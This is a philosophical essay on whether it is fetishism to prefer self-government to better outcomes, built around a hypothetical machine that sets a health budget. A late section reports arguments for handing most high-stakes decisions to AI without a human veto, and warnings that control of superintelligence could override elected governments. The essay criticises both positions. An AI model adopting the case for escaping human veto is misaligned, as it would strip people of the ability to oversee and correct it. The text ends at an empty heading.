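# Is It Fetishism to Value Self-Government over Better Outcomes?

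## Self-government, outcomes and the charge of fetishism

Self-government is an arrangement in which the people subject to collective decisions make them, directly or through representatives they control. Few theorists deny that its results count for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry cites, among other evidence, Amartya Sen's finding that democracies with a reasonably free press do not suffer major famines. Theorists disagree about whether anything besides results counts in its favor. Some philosophers, and many citizens, think a people has reason to go on governing itself even if experts, foreign rulers or machines would govern better. Critics reply that this view mistakes a means for an end, an error sometimes called fetishism.

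### The health budget

Suppose a country's legislature votes each year on how to divide the public health budget among hospitals, vaccines, ambulances and other services. Ten thousand people a year die of illnesses that timely treatment would have cured. A company offers a system that would divide the money instead, and everyone knows that its budgets would reduce these deaths to nine thousand a year, at the same cost and without leaving any region or group worse off. The system would hold this power for ten years, and the country could not revoke it during that time. Some citizens accept that the system would save a thousand lives a year but still oppose it, saying that the country should decide how to spend its health money.

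A thousand lives a year is a lot to set against a sentence like that, so it is natural to look for a better reason for the refusal. The law of automated decisions offers many. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who insist on a human in an automated process rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including slowing the process down and keeping somebody employed. The four that matter most for the health budget are catching errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and making sure that someone answers for the result.

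Error-catching is the easiest to appreciate. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no reply came. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of the fraud findings MIDAS made on its own were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the figure was 44 per cent, which is still scandalous, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways that make the reviewers look more effective than they were. Even so, people can want a reviewer there to reduce errors without holding any theory of self-government.

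Self-government often comes with giving people reasons for decisions. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for sharing out humanitarian aid that is allowed to queue cases for review but not to reject anyone. A person makes the final decision, and the applicant can ask that person why. The paper justifies this design on the grounds that some mistakes waste a trip, but others leave a person without aid.

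Suppose the health budget system meets all of these demands. The thousand lives already allow for the system's errors, so a reviewer who overrode it would on balance kill people. The system publishes its reasons in language that patients can follow and challenge, and doctors and officials still meet patients face to face. The company pays for failures, and a minister answers for the results. Suppose too that the country has found a way to make this fair to the minister, though one may doubt that she can fairly take the blame for budgets she did not set. Citizens who would now accept the system never had an objection about self-government, but those who still refuse believe that the decision should be ours whatever its quality, which is the belief that critics call a fetish.

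Self-government is not among the nine jobs that Crootof and colleagues list. The closest is a "stand-in" role, in which the official represents other humans or human values, but that is different from the people governing themselves. Crootof and colleagues offer the list as illustrative, and they allow that a regulator might want a human present even if that somewhat reduces performance.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a distinction that helps to separate human involvement in decisions from self-government. In some processes, no decision can be made without a human contribution. Others run without one, but humans can stop or change them. Baum and Laux call the first role "constitutive", in a purely causal sense unrelated to the constituents of a good life discussed below. A clerk whose signature every decision needs has this role, however routine the signature,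 and a country could employ thousands of such clerks without its citizens having any say over what they sign. Baum and Laux also describe "anticipatory" control, in which people set the limits within which a system operates and revise them as they see how it behaves. A legislature that could rewrite the budget system's instructions every spring would have this kind of control, and many would say that the country was still governing itself, even though no human touched a single budget line. To rule out such control, the grant in the example runs for ten years without recall.

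Replacing the machine with a panel of foreign doctors who have the same record and the same ten-year grant separates two objections that sound alike. The doctors' budgets would have human authorship, meaning that they would come from and express the intentions of human beings, but they would not be self-government. Someone who would accept the doctors but not the machine cares about human authorship, while someone who refuses both cares about who rules.

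### Means, parts and the meaning of "better"

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it causes. An umbrella is valuable in this way, so its owner doesn't mind leaving it at home on a dry day. Intrinsic value, in the broad sense that this debate needs, is value that does not reduce to a thing's effects. Wedding rings can have this kind of value, since most couples would want their original rings back even if a jeweller made perfect copies that did everything the originals do. Some philosophers use "intrinsic" more strictly, for value that does not derive from any other value. The rings would lack intrinsic value in this sense, since they matter because of the marriage. Self-government might lack it too, if it matters because of freedom or equality, but it could still matter for more than its effects.

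A constituent of flourishing is part of a good human life and not only a cause of one. A slow movement is part of a concert in this sense, while rehearsal only helps to bring a good concert about. People often say that friendship is a constituent of flourishing. Friends lend money and ease stress, but a person who lost all her friends and got the same money and calm from elsewhere would still have lost something.

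Instrumentalism is the view that a form of government is justified only by its results compared with those of its alternatives. To an instrumentalist, self-government is a tool like an umbrella, though perhaps a very good one. The citizens who refuse the budget system must value self-government for more than its results, as people value the ring or the friendship.

They might make a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument from liberty that a group, like an individual, has a right within limits to make bad decisions about its own affairs. But such a right gives others a reason not to take those decisions away, without giving the group a reason to keep making them. In the health-budget case, the legislature would hand over the power voluntarily, and some philosophers discussed in the Encyclopedia think a people may use its right of self-determination to set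 up undemocratic institutions. So the refusing citizens need to show that governing is valuable to those who do it, or that they owe it to one another to govern.

The system decides better in the sense that its decisions have better outcomes. Outcomes are what decisions bring about, such as income, health, safety and justice, not counting any value in how people made them. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in politics makes people more active and more thoughtful. If he was right, those effects of self-government count as outcomes too, and a critic has to subtract their loss from the machine's advantage. Suppose that the thousand lives are what remains after the subtraction.

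Some invented numbers show why the definition matters. Let a typical citizen's life score 100 under the system and 90 under the legislature, counting outcomes only. Let *s* stand for whatever governing oneself adds to a life directly, as one of its parts. If the two simply add up, which they may not, the totals are:

- under the system: 100
- under the legislature: 90 + *s*

Keeping self-government lowers the citizen's other welfare by ten points, whatever the value of *s*, but it makes the citizen's life worse overall only if *s* is below ten. An instrumentalist holds that *s* is zero. A defender who shows that *s* is above zero refutes that claim but does not show that the country should refuse the system, because *s* could be only two.

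So "giving up welfare to keep self-government" has to mean giving up other welfare. Otherwise each side can win by definition. The critic can call the ten points a loss of welfare, as though someone had already shown *s* to be zero. The defender can reply that governing is part of welfare, so a self-governing people never gives anything up. The sum also leaves out the view that citizens owe it to each other to rule as equals even if nobody's life goes better for it. That duty would be a reason to refuse the machine, but it would be a matter of justice between citizens, which *s* does not measure.

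### Rule worship

The charge of fetishism has a model in moral philosophy. J. J. C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) compares the two theories now called act and rule utilitarianism. An extreme utilitarian judges each action by its own consequences, while a restricted utilitarian judges actions by rules and only the rules by their consequences. Smart asked the reader to imagine a rule that gives the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases, and a person who has calculated, with full confidence, that the present case is an exception. He thought that a person who obeyed the rule anyway, when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery, would be making an idol of it, and he called this "superstitious rule-worship".

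Smart's illustration is about sailors who navigate by an almanack that gives the right position 99 times in 100, because the direct calculation, which never fails, takes too long. Using the almanack is sensible. But suppose that one day they do make the calculation, find that it contradicts the almanack, and steer by the almanack anyway. Smart also imagined a race of sailors so devoted to the almanack that they throw overboard anyone who mentions calculating.

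In the accusation against the refusing citizens, self-government corresponds to the almanack and the budget system to the calculation. The charge is that the citizens have come to revere self-government because it has mostly turned out well, and now keep to it even though a thousand people die each year as a result.

But Smart allowed a wide exception. If the navigator is likely to make a mistake in the direct calculation, it is rational again to stick to the almanack. The same goes for a person whose own interests bias the calculation. Smart's example is an unhappily married man who exaggerates his misery and underrates the harm a divorce would do to his children. In any real version of the health-budget case, the company selling the system would help produce the figure of a thousand lives, and some legislators would be glad to avoid hard choices. Citizens who refused the system on those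 grounds would be following Smart's advice. The charge of fetishism has its full force only when there is no doubt about the margin, which will not happen often outside philosophers' examples.

Smart also distinguished whether an act is right from whether it is useful to praise it. On his theory, a man who saves a drowning stranger in 1938 acts wrongly if the stranger turns out to be Hitler, but people should still praise him because they want more rescuers. An instrumentalist could likewise say that the citizens were wrong to refuse this time but should be praised, because a country benefits from having stubborn people.

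The comparison is weak because the restricted utilitarian had already agreed with Smart that rules get their authority from their consequences, so Smart could accuse him of forgetting his own reason for following them. The refusing citizens have not agreed to that. In a later book, *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart did accuse deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong apart from their results, of "rule worship", but only where he traced their conflict with utilitarianism to confusion. He wrote that in the most attractive deontological theories the conflict comes from a principle of justice or fairness, and he set those aside for separate treatment. By that standard, a critic who calls the citizens fetishists because they would accept worse outcomes must first show that self-government has no value beyond its effects.

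### Who has used the word

Two legal scholars have put "fetish" in their titles, but neither is attacking self-government. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) is about American regulatory agencies and the legal obstacles they must clear before they can act: studies, hearings, public comment and review in court. Lawyers defend these as guards against capture, the control of an agency by the interests it regulates, but Bagley argues that they often contribute to it. He cites a study of ninety federal rules on toxic air pollution, in which industry sent 81 per cent of the public comments and public interest groups sent 4 per cent.

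Bagley's argument resembles Smart's, since Bagley thinks lawyers go on revering procedures that fail to deliver the expected benefits. But he objects to the obstacles these procedures create, not to who holds power. Congress and the president would keep their authority over the agencies, which would be freer to do what the public has asked of them. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument because they value self-government.

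Zalnieriute's *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* is even further from the charge. She applies the phrase to the belief that transparency and due process can restrain the power of governments and technology companies that use AI. She argues that while regulators perfect their audits and impact assessments, nobody asks how much power those governments and companies should have in the first place. Her remedies include breaking up and taxing AI companies and making the technology a public utility. She complains that people have too little control. Cintron (2020), in *Democracy as Fetish*, discusses the rhetoric of democracy and how far it is from the practice.

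One philosopher, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), does use "fetish" in the same sense as the critics of the refusing citizens. *Why We Should Stop Fetishizing Democracy* replies to Robert Talisse, who argued in *Overdoing Democracy* (2019) that democracy is valuable in itself, that this calls for constant public deliberation, and that such deliberation polarises people who mix mostly with their own kind. Talisse wanted to make room for life outside politics, but Ahlstrom-Vij proposed giving up the premise that democracy is valuable in itself. He calls democracy a fetish because people credit it with a value independent of its results, which he doubts it has, and because they pursue it obsessively, like someone whose fixation on exercise ruins his health. In his usage, the belief about value is enough by itself to make a fetish. He adds that a fetish can be useful. When kings claimed to rule by divine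 right, the belief that popular rule is good in itself was a helpful myth to set against theirs.

Ahlstrom-Vij's main evidence is that believing in democracy's intrinsic value has done harm in the United States, but a harmful belief can still be true. He argues more directly that real democracies cannot get their value from a perfect one, because a fine ideal does not make every attempt to reach it fine, as revolutions show. This counts against Talisse, but not against someone who thinks that ordinary, imperfect self-government is already part of living well. Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that such a defence may be open to others, but argues that Talisse cannot use it because a democracy that is destroying itself has negative value, though a negative total in the sum above does not show that *s* is zero.

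He also does not discuss any case like the health budget. To readers who worry that instrumentalism might one day favour a competent autocrat, he answers that hardly any autocracies in history have served their people well. That is a fair reply about autocrats, but the budget case assumes that undemocratic rule does serve people well, and his article does not discuss machines. "Fetishism" is therefore a word that at least one critic uses, and also a convenient label for a wider family of arguments. The philosophers Richard Arneson and Jason Brennan have developed these arguments furthest, whatever they call the mistake. Anyone who believes in joint authorship, the idea that a state's actions can express its citizens' shared intentions, has to answer them.

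## The argument that self-government is only a tool

The case against the refusing citizens goes in five steps:

1. Political decisions exert power over people, including people who disagree with them.
2. Only the interests and rights of the people under that power can justify it.
3. Who makes a decision adds nothing to those interests and rights, apart from the results of having them make it.
4. So only its results can justify a form of government.
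5. So anyone who would keep self-government when another arrangement had better results is treating a means as an end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Arneson with a shorter version of the argument, which goes directly from the claim about what can justify power to the conclusion that only results matter. That step works only if people have no interest in governing for its own sake, so the argument also needs the claim about authorship, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

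Hardly anyone denies that political decisions exert power over people. Jean-Jacques Rousseau perhaps came closest to denying it. He thought that people who form a political community agree to follow its general will, the will of the community as a whole. This suggests that citizens who obey the law are not obeying somebody else, though that seems less plausible for those who voted against it.

Other philosophers also deny that only interests and rights can justify power. Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron think that a fair way of settling disagreements can justify it too. Estlund (2009) argues that political justifications must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, his term for what John Rawls called reasonable ones. On that principle, rulers can lack a justification for their power even when their decisions are right.

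The claim that authorship adds nothing has the most opponents. Niko Kolodny thinks democracy is part of relational equality, the ideal that no one is socially superior or inferior to anyone else. Thomas Christiano thinks people have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. Believers in joint authorship also reject the claim.

Joseph Raz derived his instrumentalism from a theory of authority. *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, which disagrees with him, explains that he considered an authority legitimate when people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. They can do better because the authority knows more or because it is better placed to coordinate them. Neither reason depends on whether they took part in the decision.

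### The mountain and the beach

Arneson (2004), who calls himself an egalitarian liberal and a democrat, argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* that people have a right to political power only so far as their having it leads to the best consequences overall. He applies to power a character's claim in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle* that things belong to the people who are good for them. In his view, nobody is born with a right to an equal say, just as no duke is born with a right to rule. His *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* applies the same view to whole systems, arguing that a legitimate democracy is legitimate because it does better for people over time than any feasible alternative.

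He returned to the subject in *The Supposed Right to a Democratic Say* (2009). The same collection of debates has a chapter by Elizabeth Anderson on democracy's instrumental and non-instrumental value. Anderson thinks justice requires that every member of a society be able to take part in it as a full democratic citizen, so on her view people cannot fully relate as equals without democracy.

Ten years later, in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson called any political regime "a tool" and offered two examples to show that people can lack a right to a say. In one, five strangers are in danger high on a mountain, on a slope so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are novices. The novices propose that everyone have an equal say about the way down, since the decision affects everyone equally. The mountaineers object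 that nobody has a right to take part in decisions when doing so makes the decisions worse and causes other people serious, avoidable harm. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, who use their greater strength to force the novices to accept their rule.

He considers whether people in such danger have a weak right to a say that is hard to see because the need to survive outweighs it. So he lowers the stakes to broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and still sees no such right. He also argues that the stakes in politics are always high, so even if there were some small reason to avoid hierarchy, it would be outweighed. But an outweighed reason still has some weight, so in the sum from the health-budget case, this second argument only puts *s*, the value of governing oneself, below ten, while instrumentalism needs it to be zero. The argument also relies on how high the stakes are, when a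 small reason for self-government should be weighed against how much better the alternative would be. Experts might do only slightly better than voters even on matters of life and death.

Arneson responds to the complaint that people tolerate in an emergency what they would not tolerate for long by making the mountain so tall that the party spends the rest of its life coming down. He thinks the case for the mountaineers remains as strong as before, or that any problem comes from five people having to live so close together. This is much harder to accept. After twenty years on the mountain, the novices would no longer be novices. The party would also be deciding more than the route, such as how fast to travel and what to do in the evenings, and experience of mountains gives no special authority over those decisions.

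The other example is closer to the health budget. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and the sunbathers have a duty to help. A few of them are trained lifeguards who can organise a rescue that saves everyone if the others follow their instructions. Arneson concludes that the sunbathers have a duty to obey, since a person who insists on his own ineffective way of helping has not helped. The lifeguards' authority rests on the needs of the refugees, not the needs of the people they command, so Arneson has to read the second step of the argument as covering everyone affected. In a country, the people who must obey and the people who need help are mostly the same, and the thousand patients whom the budget system would save are in the position of the refugees. This is a serious problem for citizens who want to keep deciding, although it is some help to them that they would give up their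 say for ten years, while the sunbathers do so only for an afternoon.

Arneson also denies that the competent have a right to rule. Experts might write better laws and still leave people with worse lives, because sharing power can make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. He supports democracy for such reasons. He worries that climate change may require authoritarian solutions, because voters would have to make large sacrifices for future generations and distant strangers, but he thinks it is too early to say.

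Arneson also leaves open what counts as a good result, and allows an instrumentalist to include relational equality. He imagines Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, with a stable Protestant majority that votes to subordinate Catholics in many ways, although every Catholic can vote. An undemocratic government might produce a more equal society. But he also describes democracy as part of what makes up relational equality, so an instrumentalist who adopts this standard counts democracy itself as part of a good result. That instrumentalist already accepts that self-government has some value beyond its effects, and disputes only how much.

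### Arguing by elimination

The Encyclopedia describes Steven Wall's 2007 article as a negative argument. Wall tries to show that the values people usually cite to defend democracy apart from its results do not justify it, leaving only its results to justify it.

Equality is the most popular of these values, but it does not guarantee self-government. Arneson points out that Kolodny's ideal requires citizens to have equal influence but does not require them to have any influence at all. The ideal would be met if a random process that no citizen controlled settled every political question, because everyone's influence would be equal at zero. A budget system that nobody could steer, including the company, would seem to meet it too. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick 2018) also concludes that egalitarian considerations do not make a compelling case for representative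 democracy in general, although it says they can help decide which kind to have.

An argument by elimination can fail by leaving out a candidate, and a defender of self-government can say that equality was the wrong place to look for its value. Li (2022) replies this way to Wall, who has argued for plural voting, in which some citizens get more votes than others. Li answers that people's interest in being equal authors of their polity is part of what equal citizenship means. Authorship requires more than equality, because people with no influence at all are equal without being authors of anything. Li's reply still needs an account of why authorship is worth having. Until someone supplies one, Wall can treat authorship as one more candidate to reject.

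### Brennan's hammer

In *What Is Democracy Worth?* (2016), a short piece based on his book *Against Democracy*, Jason Brennan asks whether we should value democracy as we value a hammer, a painting or a person. People value hammers for what they do, and use a wrench instead when it would work better. They value paintings partly for what they express and who made them, so an ugly scribble on a napkin is worth a fortune if Picasso drew it. They value persons as ends in themselves. Brennan thinks democracy is "nothing more than a hammer". He holds that we are obliged to use a better hammer if we find one, and that there is a good chance we already know what it is.

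Brennan's main argument in the piece is against pure proceduralism, the view that we can judge a democracy's decisions only by how it made them. He imagines a majority that deliberates impeccably and then votes to permit the rape of children. A pure proceduralist would have to call this permissible, which is absurd. But the refusing citizens are not pure proceduralists. They agree that the legislature's budgets are worse, and they can value governing themselves without thinking that it makes every decision right. Brennan also defines instrumentalism loosely here, as the view that a way of making decisions is justified "at least in part" by its tendency to find right answers. Most of his opponents could accept that, so he needs a further argument to show that democracy has no other value.

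The painting example helps his opponents, since people care who made a painting apart from anything the object does. Christiano, reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, instead locates democracy's intrinsic value in the equal distribution of political power, though he thinks the power itself is valuable only as an instrument. Similarly, inherited money is merely useful, but a daughter who gets half as much as her brothers has a complaint about how her parents regarded her as well as about the money. If Christiano is right, even a tool like a hammer can matter beyond its usefulness when only some people get one.

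Talisse, whose view Ahlstrom-Vij was attacking, suggests that democracy could be useful without being merely a tool. A walking stick and physical fitness are both good for hiking, but only the stick is merely a tool, because fitness is part of what makes a hike go well and hiking makes people fitter. He thinks democracy and the relationships people build outside politics support each other in the same way.

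In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan also argues that citizens have a right to be governed by competent people who use their power competently. He compares voters to jurors, who can take away a person's liberty and so owe it to the defendant to pay attention to the evidence. The comparison is a good one, but it supports a different standard from the duty to use the better hammer. A defendant has a right to a competent jury, not to the best jury in the country. A legislature that budgets conscientiously might meet this standard and still lose a thousand more patients a year than a brilliant machine would. The right to competence would then allow citizens to keep the legislature, though the duty to use the better hammer would require them to replace it. A defendant whose jurors slept through the trial also seems to have a complaint even if they guessed correctly, which suggests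 that people care about how others decide their fate as well as about the result.

Brennan's candidate for a better tool is epistocracy, in which people with more political knowledge have more political power. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe the two standard objections, that reasonable people will disagree about who knows more and that the people selected may be biased, even unintentionally. Arneson adds that a test could identify people who know a lot about public affairs, but such people can serve bad ends as well as good ones, and nobody has a clue how to test for good judgement about justice. Brennan maintains that nobody has tried epistocracy. Christiano disagrees, citing the Soviet Union and China, whose rulers claimed to know the people's true interests, and the nineteenth-century European states that gave the vote only to the propertied. He admits that the European evidence is unclear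 because those countries were also at an earlier stage of development. An instrumentalist can accept all these objections, since they only cast doubt on whether a better tool is available.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The third step contradicts what the refusing citizens believe. If nothing else supports that step, the argument is circular, and calling their belief a "fetish" insults them without strengthening the argument.

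So the critic needs other support, and the mountain example gives some. If self-government had great value for everyone in all circumstances, it would be odd to feel so little inclination to give the novices a vote. But strangers roped together have no shared institutions or history, and a person might well value self-government in a country without valuing a vote on which gully to climb down.

A theory of value could show more thoroughly that self-government is only a tool. According to the Encyclopedia, classical utilitarianism gives fairness and liberty no intrinsic value, so it can judge democracy only by its results. But this argument proves far too much. Mill thought that virtues are good because they promote happiness, but that people do well to love them for their own sake, and Ahlstrom-Vij counts this love as a harmless fetish. By the same reasoning, anyone who values honesty or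 friendship for itself is a fetishist, and only people who care about nothing but happiness are not. This position is consistent, but it makes the charge against the refusing citizens much less alarming, since the same charge applies to nearly everyone.

The critic also cannot show that self-government is only a tool by asking what it is good for and rejecting any answer that doesn't cite a further benefit. No intrinsic good could pass that test. If we ask what happiness is good for and are told that happy people live longer, we can ask what is good about living longer. The chain has to stop somewhere, and the critic must explain why it may stop at happiness or health but not at self-government.

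The critic's best reason for treating politics differently from friendship is in the first two steps of the argument. My friendships are mostly my own business, so I may value them for themselves and put up with the drawbacks. But voting helps decide what happens to other people, and it would be strange to tell a patient that I helped choose a worse budget because I find choosing worthwhile. The critic can therefore call it fetishism to value self-government for itself without saying the same about friendship.

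The argument that self-government is only a tool does not quite settle the matter, because people accept that parents may have enormous power over their children without producing the best results. Most people think that a court should remove a child from cruel or hopeless parents, but not from adequate ones, even if a better-organised couple next door would do a better job. This is partly because moving children harms them. It also seems to be because raising a child is valuable to the parents, and this counts for something once the child is safe. If so, the value of holding power can help to justify it, within limits set by the interests of the people under it. Citizens' power is easier to justify than parents' in one respect, since each citizen is subject to the power they share, but citizens still have to explain what is valuable about sharing it.

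### No agreed measure of "better"

The five people on the mountain all want to get down alive, so they agree on what makes a route better. In politics, people usually disagree both about what to do, such as whether to spend money on hospitals or schools, and about what would make one answer better. Singer argued that anyone who insists on their own way of arranging a shared life is, in a sense, claiming to be its dictator. Since they can't all be dictator, he thought an equal vote was a fair compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount. Waldron similarly thinks that an equal say respects each person's point of view on matters of common concern.

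Christiano starts from the fact that people understand their own interests imperfectly and other people's worse, and tend to be biased toward themselves. In his review of Brennan, he argues that people disagree too much about what treating people as equals requires to tell whether a given policy does so. But they can see that political power helps those who have it advance their interests, so giving everyone equal power is a way of treating them as equals that all of them can recognise.

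Arneson accepts that fair procedures sometimes matter apart from their results. If two people want one indivisible good and there is no relevant difference between them, he thinks it may be right to give them equal chances rather than simply pick one. But someone who believes this can still deny that democracy is an intrinsically fair way to choose a state's policies. Tossing a coin seems fair because neither person has the better claim, whereas in a political dispute one side may well have the better case. Arneson addresses the question of who is to judge in a footnote, where he suggests that a government could enact the conception of justice best supported by present evidence and argument, while accepting that this conception is very likely to be partly wrong. Whether this is acceptable would depend on the conception: he can imagine it for a party committed to something like Rawls's principles,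 but not for one committed to something like Hitler's.

This does little to help citizens who have to choose between parties that each claim the best-supported view, because even if one party is right, the others will be just as sure of themselves. But democrats have a similar problem, since people disagree about democracy too. The Encyclopedia points out that trying to settle that disagreement by a vote leads to a regress, because people may also disagree about how to hold the vote. At some point somebody has to impose a procedure on people who reject it, so disagreement alone cannot be a reason never to act on a disputed view.

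Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, tries to keep instrumentalism while staying impartial between conceptions of justice. He would judge political systems by their tendency to make good decisions, which he assesses by how well they promote knowledge and moral motivation in the people who decide. He thinks democracy does this best. The same test would also favour a machine that was better informed and better motivated than any electorate, if a machine can have motivation.

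None of this helps the refusing citizens in the health-budget case. Singer and Waldron's defense of equal votes depends on people disagreeing, and in this case everyone agrees that the system's budgets are better. The refusing citizens say that their reason for refusing does not depend on disagreement.

### Handing decisions to wiser AI

Some recent writers apply the instrumentalist argument to AI. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* mainly warns that whoever controls the first artificial superintelligence will be able to defeat any opposition, including elected governments. But its author also writes that "we don't want democracy", only a truly good form of government, and worries that locking in liberal democracy would prevent us from getting one. A commenter, who sees fixed rules largely as a response to incomplete trust in government, asks more bluntly why a benevolent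 superintelligence that deserved complete trust should not be free to do whatever is best. The author is much less hopeful than the commenter and expects totalitarianism by default.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes this case at length. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, but only after people have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, are good at moral philosophy, will keep revising their values and have done well with smaller decisions. He accepts a period in which humans decide with AI advice, but thinks a human veto after that would help no more than letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

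He says that he cannot cover the literature on whether taking part in government matters in itself, and he finds it plausible that its value is instrumental. So he asserts the claim about authorship without arguing for it. One reader at Forethought asked an AI to criticise the essay and posted the answer, which included the same complaint. Another reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk a hundred steps for a drink but would still not choose to live in a cage. But the pheasant is a better argument for personal freedom than for self-government. As a third reader remarked, people might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent AI emperor than they have now.

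Adelstein has a second argument for anyone who thinks that participation matters. He expects almost all future minds to be digital and thinks that AIs would be more likely than humans to take the interests of digital minds seriously. He estimates that a handoff could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say, and he argues that no plausible value of voting could outweigh this. Like Arneson's point about high stakes, this argument would show that self-government is worth giving up, but people could still be right to value it. The argument also depends on very uncertain guesses about how many digital minds there will be and whether they will feel anything.

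Some of what he proposes would not clearly end self-government. He suggests giving political rights to digital minds, who would then outnumber and outvote humans. The people subject to the decisions would still be making them, but most would not be human. In a Forethought interview he also discusses elected AI representatives, whom voters might be able to remove. His comparison between a handoff and ordinary representative democracy works only as long as voters can remove them. Ideally, he would make an early handoff reversible through a legal process that let humans take back control.

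The chess comparison has the same weakness as the mountain one, since chess players agree about what winning is. Adelstein's own examples show how much people disagree about moral questions. Totalists think the best population is the one with the most total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra happy life makes things better only if it is happy enough. As he points out, a world that is ideal for totalists could be actively bad according to critical-level theories. People who disagree about this would also disagree about whether the AIs had governed well. He suggests testing the AIs with philosophy benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and he thinks that even if they fell short,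 they would probably get closer than humans. That may be true, but humans who have not found the answers themselves would have trouble checking it, whereas citizens who gave up control of the health budget could at least count the deaths each year.

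## The argument that governing ourselves is part of living well

Parents can explain what is valuable about raising a child, even to someone who thinks another couple would do it better. Citizens who want to keep control of the health budget need a similar explanation of what is valuable about governing, ideally one they could give to a patient whom the machine's budget would have saved. Some philosophers answer that governing uses abilities people must use to flourish. Others answer that citizens who govern make the laws they live under their own, or that governing lets a people bring about justice instead of merely receiving it. On each of these accounts, self-government is part of flourishing, so *s*, the value that governing oneself adds directly to a life, is greater than zero.

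### Political animals

Aristotle classified human beings as political animals. Ober (2021), in *We're All Political Animals*, explains that Aristotle also counted bees and ants as political, because they build a home together and share what they produce. He thought humans were more political than ants because the goods they share include justice and deliberation as well as food and shelter. Humans also have to work out the rules of their shared home themselves, rather than relying on instinct as ants do.

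Josiah Ober, a classicist and political scientist at Stanford, uses this idea to argue for democracy. It was also the subject of his 2007 article *Natural Capacities and Democracy as a Good-in-Itself*. He starts by claiming that every animal has capacities suited to its way of life, and that using them is part of its well-being. A fish that never swims is not flourishing, even if it is well fed. Humans' distinctive capacities are reason, language and a tendency to create and share public goods. Citizens who deliberate about a hard choice facing their community use all of these at once, on the matters that concern them most. The subjects of a wise king don't get to do this, and Ober thinks they are worse off for it even if the king's decisions are good.

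Ober admits that this is not quite Aristotle's own conclusion. Aristotle entertained the idea that monarchy might suit people under some conditions, although in his best state the citizens take turns ruling and being ruled. He also believed that women could not deliberate reliably and that some people were slaves by nature. Ober rejects both beliefs as plainly false.

In *What Makes Democracy Intrinsically Valuable*, an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ober tried to make the starting point less partisan by looking for capacities that even Thomas Hobbes, a severe critic of Aristotle, would have recognised. He found that both philosophers recognised reason and language and, more controversially, the ability to build complex societies. He compared people living under a tyrant to a cat that has warmth, food and petting but spends its whole life in a small cage.

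The cat in the cage cannot pounce at all, but people living under a wise king or the health-budget system still reason, argue and cooperate every day, at work, at home and in the local choir. They are more like a cat that can go anywhere in the house except the kitchen. To show that they lose much, Ober must also claim that politics is where people use these capacities most fully. That may have been true of an Athenian who spent his days in the assembly, but it is hard to believe of someone who votes every four years. A surgeon, for example, surely reasons harder when operating than when voting.

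Fitch also pointed out that humans have a long record of aggression and collective violence. If exercising a capacity were good just because the capacity is natural, a life without war would be stunted too. Ober replied that political theory should not pretend that humans lack inherent traits, which is fair but does not explain why some traits matter and others don't. Elsewhere he says that people must use their capacities in the right way. But then the value of governing does not come from nature alone, and a critic can ask where the rest comes from.

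The most familiar objection is that many people live well without politics. Epicurus advised his followers to stay out of it, and Aristotle ranked a life of contemplation above a political one in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (Lovett 2020) notes that the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded that more involvement in political decisions is the last thing people want. John Rawls used the name "civic humanism" for the view that people find the good life chiefly in politics. He thought that a state should not base its institutions on this view, because reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. A man who only wants to go fishing could complain that the country was risking his life for somebody else's ideal if it kept a worse health budget for the sake of his political capacities.

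Ober has an answer to this in *Demopolis*, which describes an imaginary democracy without liberal commitments. Residents may decline to become citizens and still have the protection of the law. They may have to pay higher taxes, since they benefit from the citizens' work, and citizens who shirk their duties face sanctions. This is a reasonable way to share the burdens of democracy, but the fisherman pays more tax because he doesn't care for politics, and he still has to live with the worse health budget.

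Martha Nussbaum has a better answer. Her list of ten central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, includes taking part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. She wants governments to secure this capability and let people decide whether to use it. A person who is fasting goes without food but, unlike a person who is starving, could eat. Crocker (2008), in *The Capabilities Approach and Deliberative Democracy*, describes Amartya Sen's related idea that it is good for people to be in charge of their own actions and not pawns in a natural or social chess game. The fisherman could accept that idea without ever attending a meeting.

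On Nussbaum's view, nobody has to take part, but having the option is valuable as well as using it. An option people never mean to use is probably worth less to them than one they use every week, though most people who never go abroad would still object to losing their passports. Her list also includes bodily health and a life of normal length, and she denies that a government can make up for a shortfall in one capability with plenty of another. So on her theory, something is wrong with either choice in the health-budget case. If the only justification the citizens can give the dying patient is that they had capacities to exercise, she is entitled to be angry.

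### Joint authorship

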